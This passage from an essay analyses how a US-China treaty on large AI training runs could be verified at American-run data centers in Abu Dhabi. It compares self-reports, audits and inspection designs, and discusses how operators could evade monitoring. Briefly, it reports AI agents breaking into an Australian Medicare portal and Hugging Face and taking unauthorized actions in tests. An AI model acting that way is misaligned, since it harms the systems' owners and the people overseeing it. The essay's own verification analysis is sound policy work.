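This division would make some kinds of cheating harder. Suppose the treaty also bound the UAE, and Emirati officials wanted a secret training run for their armed forces. If an American company controlled the software that assigns work to the chips, the officials would need its help or would have to take over a large part of the site without its noticing. They would have more freedom if G42 ran the chips alone. American control is still only a partial safeguard because, as Chavez warns, the host government could use its authority over the buildings to override it.

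Staff at the site could also expose an American violation. If OpenAI carried out a forbidden run, Oracle's staff might see which chips were busy, and G42's staff would see how much electricity and cooling the chips used. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work well. If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. The real chance could be much lower, because most staff would see only a busy data center. Beijing might also doubt that those who saw more would speak up.

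### A fixed standard and another reader

The existing records would need common rules before they could be used in a treaty. Chavez calls the oversight of the Gulf projects a "patchwork", with different arrangements for each deal. He also worries about gradual expansion. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, along with cooling and another building, until the site was much larger than the one officials had reviewed. A treaty standard would have to define a chip, a job and a continued job, and set a deadline for reporting each addition.

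The standard should also make the records hard to rewrite. Each day, the operator could compute a hash of its log, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and send it to an outside body. Each calculation would include the previous day's hash, which links the days together. The outside body would learn nothing about the customers from the hashes, but could later use them to check that nobody had changed the logs. The check would not catch a log that was false when the operator wrote it. American companies could begin sending hashes before any treaty existed, so that future inspectors would have older records to test.

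Someone other than the US government would have to receive the hashes and eventually read the records. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China govern jointly. It would receive narrowly specified records from operators and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If something looked wrong, it could request managed access, an inspection in which visitors check agreed facts while the site hides unrelated secrets.

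Daley's agreement would be weaker than the imagined ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would allow runs above a threshold if the developer declared them in advance and accepted monitoring, so that neither country surprised the other. Daley adds that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, which would include the UAE. In Abu Dhabi, the agreement would mean giving the secretariat's Chinese staff the same access to the site's records as their American colleagues.

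## The case that China would see self-reporting by an interested party

No current arrangement lets Chinese staff read the records in Abu Dhabi. Until a treaty changed that, Beijing would know only what the operator and the American government chose to tell it. Chinese writers already object to relying on what American companies say about themselves, and Dong Ting's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) makes the objection most directly.

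Dong is a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. The essay's main example is Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic first released only to selected institutions in April 2026. Dong complains that the standards for classifying Mythos as potentially catastrophic, and later certifying it as safe for wider release, came mostly from American institutions. Outsiders could not tell who had done the assessment, Dong says, and access depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Mythos is also a closed model, so outsiders cannot download and examine it. Dong concludes that, from Beijing's perspective, a system for evaluating such models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies".

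Dong wants checks that are "continuous, independent and jointly designed". The controls in the Emirates might be continuous, if G42's pilot monitoring system works as described. But they depend on the companies and on Washington, and China had no part in designing them.

Dong was writing about tests of AI models. No Chinese official or scholar seems to have discussed the Emirati sites as treaty monitoring, so any account of Beijing's reaction is an inference. That inference is fairly safe, because Washington built these controls largely to keep chips away from China.

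Dong also grants that Americans have the same problem with Chinese safety pledges, which do little to reassure Washington unless an outsider has verified them. If Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, certified that its own data center in Malaysia had run nothing forbidden, American officials would want to know who had checked.

### Who writes the rules

Other Chinese scholars care most about who sets the rules. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. She favors mutual exchange on incident reports and model-testing methods. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collects views from Cai and others, warns that these views do not represent government policy.

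Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Dong's center, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western security policy tends to treat trust as something that rules and transparency can build, whereas people in China's diplomatic culture more often see it as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, American negotiators might offer to open a data center to build trust and find that the Chinese side wanted trust first.

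Dong takes the opposite view, arguing that Cold War arms control went ahead without first establishing trust. The two are closer in practice than in theory, because Xiao also thinks AI's cross-border risks are changing the old logic and supports narrow technical cooperation despite the distrust.

Two contributors to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) discuss subjects closer to inspection. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, lists verification among the problems holding back talks on AI and nuclear weapons. Qi Haotian, writing about military AI, suggests that China and the US might one day share some testing practices and safety information to give each other "limited two-way transparency". Neither proposes visits to data centers.

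### What the government has said

Official statements are more general. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules, as Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, later urged countries not to form exclusive groups, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

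None of the three referred to data centers or inspections, but the Emirati controls fit these positions badly. They give China no reciprocal rights, and G42 has offered its monitoring system as a model for Pax Silica, the American-led technology partnership. Xiao reports that some people in Washington saw a new AI cooperation organization in Shanghai as China's answer to that partnership.

Beijing's protests against chip controls make it less likely that China would trust monitoring by US-run data centers. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that at the two governments' first official talks on AI, in May 2024, the Chinese side objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on AI chips. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching "national security" to hold back Chinese companies, according to Mondo's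 *Kina se protivi američkim mjerama protiv kineskih kompanija u oblasti vještačke inteligencije*. The complaint concerned an order telling US civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, so it shows the ministry's general attitude, not its view of the Gulf. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), which introduces an interview with Cai, describes the American measures as a campaign that has intensified for nearly a decade.

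If a treaty used the Emirati controls, Chinese officials would have to rely on part of the system they are protesting against. They could do so and keep protesting, but they would have good reason to examine the controls closely.

Chinese negotiators might also call a monitoring system biased partly to get more in return for accepting it, though the charge could still be correct. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees the American desire for safety talks as a chance to win concessions, according to the news site Domino Theory.

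### Nvidia, Claude Code and hidden functions

The Chinese government has twice raised suspicions about monitoring functions in American products. In the summer of 2025, officials summoned Nvidia executives and asked whether the company's chips could track their own location or be shut down remotely. DigiconAsia's *China scoffs at America's surprise offer to offloading downgraded AI tech* (2025), which relays CNN reporting, describes this as a sign of growing Chinese mistrust of Western technology. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, which are hidden ways to access or control a system.

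The officials may have had in mind Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have location verification. An American official could see this as a way to catch smugglers, while a Chinese buyer could see it as a foreign government tracking its equipment.

The second dispute was about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In July 2026, a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry warned that the tool had a "backdoor", alleging that some versions could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without consent (The Standard, *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the disputed function was an experiment to prevent abuse (McCann, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, 2026). This implies that the function existed, so the argument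 was largely about its purpose. Alibaba banned the tool internally (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

Neither dispute proves that an American company built a secret control into its products. The published account of the Nvidia meeting contains questions but no findings. Beijing also has an industrial reason to be suspicious, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Chinese security hawks who will tolerate American chips only as a stopgap. Dong's charge that safety language can double as industrial policy could also apply to them.

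The worry would be different in Abu Dhabi. The chips there are not China's, so Chinese officials would not fear that the chips were spying on them. But they might fear that a manufacturer able to hide a function in a chip could also make it report falsely, which would be a reason to doubt signed chip reports.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is less convincing to a doubtful reader if a cheating site could easily get one, and that depends on who writes the report. We can illustrate how much the author matters with some invented numbers.

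Suppose a Chinese official is 70 percent confident that the American side is complying. In 1,000 such cases, the Americans would comply in 700 and cheat in 300. The operator reports "clean" in all 700 honest cases and in 95 percent of the cheating cases, or 285. In the other 15, somebody confesses. Of the 985 clean reports, 700 are true, so a clean report raises her confidence only from 70 percent to 71.

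Suppose she sends Chinese inspectors instead. They make mistakes, so they report "clean" for only 95 percent of the compliant sites and for 20 percent of the cheating ones. That gives 665 true clean reports and 60 false ones:

belief after a clean report = 665 ÷ (665 + 60) ≈ 92 percent

The official may instead face an auditor that is as skilled as the inspectors but that she suspects of hiding half the violations it finds. At cheating sites, this auditor would miss 20 percent of the violations and hide half of the remaining 80 percent, so it would report "clean" 60 percent of the time. The table also includes a more suspicious official who starts at 40 percent.

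| Who reports "clean" | How often, if the site complies | How often, if the site cheats | Belief, starting from 70% | Belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 100% | 95% | 71% | 41% |
| Auditor suspected of hiding half of its findings | 95% | 60% | 79% | 51% |
| Chinese inspectors | 95% | 20% | 92% | 76% |

The inspectors help the suspicious official more than anyone else does, but they still leave her with a one-in-four doubt. Repeated visits would reduce it, as long as the inspectors did not make the same mistake every time.

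The inspectors would also raise false alarms. Out of 1,000 cases, they would report 240 real violations and 35 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be wrong. Washington would also see Chinese inspectors as an interested party, since Beijing might gain from accusing an American company. Both sides would therefore need to know beforehand what counts as evidence of a violation, which is a practical reason for Dong's demand that they design the checks together.

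### The sites in Texas

Even a perfect inspection of the Abu Dhabi campus would provide little evidence about US compliance as a whole, since an American company that meant to break the treaty would probably do it at home.

Suppose that 5 percent of American cheating would take place in Abu Dhabi. That is 15 of the 300 violations in the 1,000 imaginary cases. Inspectors who never made a mistake would catch all 15, so a clean report from them would leave 700 honest cases and 285 with violations elsewhere. The official's confidence would rise to 71 percent, the same level it reached after the operator's own statement.

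The 5 percent is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even if the true figure is much higher. At 20 percent, a flawless inspection would raise her confidence to about 74 percent. Even if half of all American cheating took place in Abu Dhabi, her confidence would rise to only 82 percent.

A company could cheat in the United States without a giant campus. A site with 25,000 chips and 50 megawatts, a quarter the size of the first block in Abu Dhabi, could finish a forbidden run in about 69 days, compared with 17 days for the whole block. Monitors would therefore have to watch many American sites much smaller than the Emirati one.

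The AI development that Chinese officials fear most also happens mainly in the United States. Lee reports that Beijing was at first skeptical of the claims about Mythos, seeing them as American hype or a pretext for cutting off Chinese access. It then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyberattack tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Beijing could not learn from a clean report from Abu Dhabi whether a laboratory in California was training the next model like Mythos on chips in Texas.

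Supporters of using the Gulf sites could reply that a treaty would also cover American territory, and that Abu Dhabi would be one of many inspected sites. That answers the objection only if the United States opens its domestic sites to inspection. Beijing might see an offer limited to the Emirates as a way to avoid inspections on American soil.

### How candid were operators in 2026?

Assuming that a cheating operator would report "clean" 95 percent of the time may sound harsh. Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how American AI companies report their own failures, though both were accidents and neither broke a treaty.

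On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency's public address for security tips. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

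OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim. It says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In 83 days, the first block in Abu Dhabi could have completed four forbidden training runs.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned to report even partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents and is using about 7,000 chips to search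 its old records for more.

The company was slow, but it did report something embarrassing that nobody else knew. That counts against the idea that American operators always hide bad news. It is weaker evidence about a deliberate violation, because managers would have chosen to break the rule and their government might support them in hiding it. Australian legislators could also press for answers in a way that Chinese legislators probably could not. A senator requested the documents, and OpenAI sent a senior executive to Australia to answer questions.

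OpenAI had a particular reason to search its records, because its agents had also hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology company, reportedly during a test. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI came across the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack came to light.

Without that attack, the company might have found the Medicare breach later or not at all. A treaty monitor would need the right to examine an operator's records even when no scandal had prompted the operator to look.

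Xiao responded to the Hugging Face episode by arguing for more cooperation when AI systems fail, noting that an open-source Chinese model had reportedly helped contain the agents. She did not accuse OpenAI of dishonesty. Dong, for whom proof matters most, opens with an outside finding. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in controlled tests. Dong does not object that a close American ally did the testing. An ally has little reason to invent bad news about American companies, so its unfavorable findings are easy to believe, but favorable ones would probably need more support.

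### An auditor under the White House accord

The Trump administration has since endorsed outside checks on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord calls for companies to install controls on their models, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

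Beijing would probably not see such an auditor as neutral. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the signatories will meet to write the industry's standards themselves. This is close to what Cai said China would not accept, except that American companies would be defining the framework along with the government.

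The politics around the accord would also give China reason for distrust. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) relays a report that the administration increasingly depends on private companies to assess and control their own systems.

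The auditor would also be checking whether a company's controls work as the company intends, not whether the company is complying with a treaty. If OpenAI's managers approved a training run above the treaty limit, the run could pass every control, and the auditor could truthfully report that the controls were sound. An auditor would have to measure total FLOP to catch the violation, and the accord, as reported, does not require that.

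The accord also would not cover every company at the Abu Dhabi site. OpenAI and Nvidia signed it, but Oracle and G42 did not, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing. The people best able to see the site's power supply and job records may therefore work for companies that have not promised any audit.

The accord could still be a starting point. Its signatories accept in principle that someone outside a company should check its claims, and it leaves open turning its measures into law. A treaty auditor, though, would need a mandate from both governments and a duty to report to both. Choussat and Khoja's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes something similar, with auditors who have comprehensive access to major AI companies.

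### When a false report can be caught

Self-reports can still be useful. Under nuclear nonproliferation treaties, governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors then check those declarations, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes.

The belief example can show how much a declaration adds to an inspection. Suppose the Chinese inspectors in Abu Dhabi had no declaration from the operator listing its chips and jobs, and therefore missed half of all cheating instead of a fifth. Their clean report would raise the official's confidence from 70 percent to about 82, instead of 92. The declaration therefore adds ten points when inspectors can check it, compared with the one point that the operator's word added on its own.

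The risk of exposure also affects whether an operator cheats in the first place. If a violator keeps its gain when it escapes and pays a penalty when caught, cheating is worthwhile only when:

(1 − chance of being caught) × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

If only a confession can expose the operator, and cheating leads to a confession 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain to deter cheating. If inspectors catch 80 percent of cheating, a penalty of a quarter of the gain is enough. Dong asks for this kind of arrangement, in which mechanisms make deception "harder and more costly" and nobody depends on goodwill.

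Beijing may already be willing to use American self-reports for some purposes. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These warnings would be self-reports, but they can be useful without an inspection because a government that warns a rival about its own runaway system usually wants the rival to believe it. A certificate of compliance is harder to trust without an inspection, because a government that is cheating also wants its rival to believe the certificate.

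The deterrent works only if someone imposes the penalty. An American company that broke the limit on its own could expect punishment from Washington. If Washington had ordered the run, China would have to impose the penalty, perhaps by leaving the treaty and resuming its own large training runs. Governments are also reluctant to accuse each other. Uppsala University (2026) points out that states have historically not requested special inspections of suspected violators that had a great power as a patron. The UAE has such a patron, and the United States is a great power itself. The Uppsala proposal would therefore let unusual patterns in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another first.

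## Proposals for joint or international inspection

A Chinese official cannot rely on an operator's certificate or an ally's audit, because she cannot be sure that bad news would reach her. A third view of the Emirati sites, based on that doubt, is that they could help verify a treaty, but only once China, or a body that China trusts, can send its own people inside.

Three research groups have published four designs for such inspections, none for a specific site. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI, contributed to three of the designs, so they are not fully independent. None came from a Chinese institution, so they do not yet meet Dong's demand for checks that both sides design together.

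### A council of two

The most detailed design is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries then join. The drafters call their numbers best guesses. They sort training runs by size:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
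- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically at the site, must approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.

(The drafters' own commentary describes the middle band as needing reports but no approval, which contradicts the article.)

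This ban starts at a hundredth of the imagined treaty's 10²⁶ FLOP limit. On the earlier assumptions, the first 200-megawatt block in Abu Dhabi, with 100,000 chips, would reach that threshold in about four hours. Inspectors would have to sign for any training job that ran longer than that on a group of 1,000 chips. They could not fly in for each job, so they would have to live nearby.

The draft also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters, must update the register every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates the monitoring, which can include resident inspectors, cameras and re-running declared work. If the body cannot get enough assurance about a site, the operator has to switch the chips off, so it gains nothing by being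 hard to inspect.

A country that suspects a violation at a site can demand a visit, called a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and both countries must accept the inspection team. At most 20 challenge inspections a year can take place on each country's territory.

But the Executive Council has to approve every challenge inspection unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China. Washington could therefore block a visit to an American-run site, whether in Abu Dhabi or Texas. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The proposal instead lets a single member stop an inspection, and gives that power to the two countries most likely to suspect each other.

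Disputes raise the same problem. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the dispute goes to the Council, which is unlikely to find either of its two founders in violation because each has a veto.

The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the technical body to give both governments all the raw information, without filtering or withholding any of it. Each government also runs its own verification effort. Chinese officials would therefore see the evidence even if no one ever delivered a verdict. China could then act on it under an article that permits "protective actions", up to sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Governments would probably want some intermediate step between a vetoed complaint and a military strike.

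### Counting chips before judging anyone

Scher and Thiergart propose a lighter system, built on the chip counts and cameras described earlier. Each country would keep a registry of its AI chips, and visiting inspectors would try to locate a random sample of the listed chips. National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the report compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaties.

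The two researchers refer only to "international inspectors" and leave enforcement and collective decisions out of their scope. Inspectors under their scheme would therefore produce a count, and someone else would have to decide what any discrepancy means.

The proposals set a demanding standard. Because a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, verification should make it far more costly, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A 17-day run on the Abu Dhabi block would then take more than four and a half years. Inspectors would have to leave fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 chips unwatched, so accounting for 98 percent of them would not be enough.

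### A building that neither side controls alone

In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed moving the most delicate part of the check to a separate place. Their report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a "neutral mutually verified data center". The process has four steps:

1. The operator's own data center, whose hardware both sides have inspected, produces short digital fingerprints of everything its chips do. These work like the hashes described earlier.
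2. The operator sends encrypted copies of the work to the neutral data center, where computers confirm that the copies match the fingerprints.
3. Software that both sides have reviewed tests the work against the treaty's rules.
4. Both sides receive the result, and the facility deletes the data.

Under one proposal, a third country or an international institution would run the facility. Both sides would monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory, in case somebody attacked the site to steal the data.

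In the system Harack and his co-authors describe, checking is continuous, so nothing has to trigger a visit. Software would decide most cases, and people could step in when its results were ambiguous. They do not settle who these people would be or take a position on whether an international institution should oversee the system.

Harack and his colleagues prefer to put the facility in a country that is not strongly aligned with either side. They also suggest building several facilities in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its facility down.

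Another proposed use of neutral territory is to discourage either country from quitting the agreement. If the United States and China each moved some of their own AI chips there, either would lose those chips by quitting. The two countries could increase the number of chips gradually and in step. American chips in Abu Dhabi do not deter withdrawal in this way today, because a government friendly to Washington controls the territory and the United States would probably keep them running if it left a treaty.

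The neutral data center is still a proposal. Its designers write that its security problems have no publicly known robust solutions, and that mutual verification would make them harder. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's view that visits could start immediately, because counting chips is much easier than proving what the chips computed.

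### An agency that nobody has to ask

A fourth design comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from an April 2026 research sprint at Uppsala University in Sweden. They started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two countries rely on each side's own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many countries use an institution's staff about 47 percent of the time. The researchers prefer an institution when many countries are involved because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

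One proposal is to create a new agency organized like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has experience working with industry. Its technical side would follow the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which relies on a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities. The AI agency's network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information operators volunteered. On-site inspections would supplement this data, with routine visits to the largest sites.

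The most original part is the trigger described earlier, in which an unusual pattern in the data sets off an inspection, so no government has to accuse a country that a great power protects. This would remove the veto that weakens MIRI's draft. It would also move the argument earlier, since the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual.

It is hard to decide when monitoring data should trigger an inspection. Suppose an agency checks data from 100 sites daily, or 36,500 times a year. If 1 percent of checks on harmless sites raise a false alarm, the agency must make 365 unnecessary inspections a year. Limiting these to 20 would require a false alarm rate of about one in 1,800. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the triggers still need to be calibrated.

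Recruiting is another problem. The proposal puts the pay of chemical and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that could not hire people who understood the newest systems would depend on the operators to explain them. The proposal also does not specify who would judge a disputed finding, and it sets aside whether Washington and Beijing would accept such a treaty.

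### An agency without China

The United States could found an inspection agency with friendly governments and leave China out. Harack and colleagues describe two models that would suit such a "minilateral" agreement, meaning one among a few countries. In the first, an international body certifies that each member has written the agreed standards into its own law. In the second, members send experts to review each other, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The Emirates could join easily, and inspectors from, say, Japan or Britain would be more independent than G42 or OpenAI.

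Such an agency could raise standards at the campus and catch an operator that was deceiving Washington, but it would do much less to reassure Beijing. A Chinese official would probably trust its inspectors about as much as she trusted the suspected auditor in the earlier example, whose clean report raised her confidence from 70 to 79 percent.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved its lead, since it could then regulate the leading developers at home. In that case, it would not have to convince China. MIRI's drafters doubt that the lead is large enough. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

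### Who answers for a foreign site

None of the four designs has rules for a data center that one treaty member's companies run in a third country. They are mostly written for cases where a government opens sites on its own territory to inspection.

MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest, requiring the country where a suspected site stands to grant access, whoever owns the machines. For a site in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would therefore have to join the treaty. It would have a strong reason to, because the draft allows only members to own or operate large numbers of AI chips. If a company in one country employs somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, the commentary calls for each government to answer for the part that happens under its authority. The commentary also suggests moving important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew.

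The draft does not settle which government would answer for an American violation in Abu Dhabi. It requires each member to stop forbidden training by anyone "within its jurisdiction", but the UAE has authority over the place and the United States over its companies, so China could complain about either. If it complained about the UAE, the Emiratis would have five days to explain a training run that OpenAI had designed and that Emirati officials might know nothing about. A treaty would have to make both governments responsible or name one responsible government for each site.

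The draft also conflicts with the Emirati plan to defend the campus by scattering it. Under the draft, the technical body could order a country to gather its chips into fewer buildings. The draft lists as an advantage that other countries could more easily watch and strike chips in a few places if a government tried to break out of the treaty.

Scher and Thiergart, too, treat location as more important than ownership. Because American companies have built data centers in the Gulf, inspectors would need the cooperation of one more government.

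### Three arrangements for Abu Dhabi

The three obvious ways to apply these designs to the campus are to pair Chinese inspectors with American ones, send an international team, or have the UAE host a shared verification facility. The campus's published terms provide for none of these. The table lists the main rights the parties would have to add.

| Arrangement | From the Emirati government | From operators and their customers | From Washington and Beijing |
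|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inspectors | Entry, residence and legal protection for Chinese inspectors; access to every building with AI chips, including scattered ones | Access to racks, chip lists and job logs; consent from tenants to disclose agreed facts about their work | American permission for Chinese inspectors to see controlled hardware; freedom for each inspector to report home |
| International team | The same protections for the agency's staff; live data on the site's electricity use | A direct feed of monitoring data to the agency; admission within a fixed time after a trigger | No veto over a triggered visit; Chinese staff in the agency; full reports to both capitals |
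| Shared verification facility | A building that Emirati officials cannot enter or shut down on their own | Inspection of the hardware that makes the fingerprints; encrypted copies of the work for testing | Joint control of doors and software; a right for each to wipe the machines |

The Bureau of Industry and Security could require G42 to admit treaty inspectors as a condition of renewing its export status, which has an April 2027 deadline. That condition would not bind G42's American tenants, whose duties would have to come from American law or from new clauses in their contracts with G42.

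Pairing American and Chinese inspectors would persuade Beijing most, because its own staff would see the server racks. It would also be the quickest option to arrange, because it needs no new agency. The Chinese inspector would do most of the skeptical checking, while the American inspector would mostly protect secrets and confirm what both had seen.

MIRI's version goes further by letting either inspector withhold approval from a training run, which would give Beijing power over an American company's business. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion, so the first 200 megawatts account for roughly $6 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, a refusal that idled all 200 megawatts would waste over $3 million a day. American negotiators would probably insist on a deadline for objections and an appeals process. Inspectors who could observe and report but not stop a job would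 be easier to accept, and would still give Beijing most of the information it wants.

A clean report from an international team would reassure Beijing slightly less than one from Chinese inspectors. In the earlier example, Chinese inspectors who found no violation raised the official's confidence from 70 percent to 92 percent. If international inspectors were equally skilled but she suspected them of hiding a tenth of what they found, their clean report would raise it to 89 percent. That small loss may be worth accepting, because Washington would believe the team's accusations more readily than those of Chinese officials.

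The team's weakness would be its data. In the Emirates, the agency's network would rely on electricity figures from an Emirati supplier, export records from the US government and usage data from G42, all sources that China has reason to doubt. The agency would need its own meters and its own copy of the chip list, or a cheat could prevent the trigger from ever being met.

The shared facility suits Abu Dhabi least. The UAE is not the unaligned host that Harack and his colleagues have in mind, because it has favored export status, hosts American troops and has reportedly broken with China over AI. Joint control of the doors would help, but Emirati forces would still surround the building. The Iranian strikes also show that a physical attack is a real risk.

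Even with the facility, the campus would need inspection, because both sides would first have to examine the hardware that produces the fingerprints. To re-run one chip-hour in a thousand from the first block, the facility would need about 100 chips of the same speed, which would fit in a modest building almost anywhere. If the UAE's political alignment were the obstacle, the parties could inspect the hardware in Abu Dhabi and put the facility in a country that both found acceptable.

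### Abu Dhabi as a trial site

Inspections could reasonably start in the Gulf, even though it holds only a small share of American computing power. Washington might find it easier to admit Chinese inspectors to a commercial campus in the Emirates than to one in Texas, since they would not have to enter the United States. Both sides could then test the procedures before anything important depended on them.

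Less than a twentieth of the planned Abu Dhabi campus is ready or nearly ready, which helps this argument because monitors could specify cameras, meters and network equipment before the remaining buildings went up. Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting every inch of an existing building could offset some of the savings from not constructing a new one. This would be a problem at the older American sites but not at most of the Abu Dhabi campus.

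MIRI also expects trials to come before a treaty. It outlines stages that begin with joint declarations and shared information. In the second stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other where their data centers are and how large they are. In the third, they would test ways of verifying chip use while negotiating the limits. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and were setting up a channel for AI incidents, which puts them somewhere near the beginning of this sequence. A first trial in Abu Dhabi could therefore be as modest as an exchange of chip lists followed by one visit to count the chips.

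The main objection is that inspecting a showcase site would prove little. Washington would choose the site, the operator would be careful to follow the rules there, and anyone planning a forbidden run would do it elsewhere. If only 5 percent of American cheating would happen in Abu Dhabi, even a flawless inspection there would barely raise a Chinese official's confidence in American compliance. The American government might also cite the visits as proof of openness and then refuse to go further.

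I think the objection is right about compliance, but a trial can still measure how good the inspectors are. The 80 percent figure for how much cheating Chinese inspectors would catch was invented, and nobody knows the real one. The two governments could measure it by having the operator stage violations. Suppose the operator hides ten, such as a mislabeled job or a rack missing from the chip list, and the inspectors find eight. If they really caught only half of violations, they would find eight or more about one time in 18, so this result would be reasonable evidence that they catch more than half.

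The detection rate measured in the staged violations in Abu Dhabi would probably be too high, because a real cheat with government backing would hide violations better than a cooperative operator. But if inspectors missed most of the staged violations, they would not be ready to inspect data centers in Texas.

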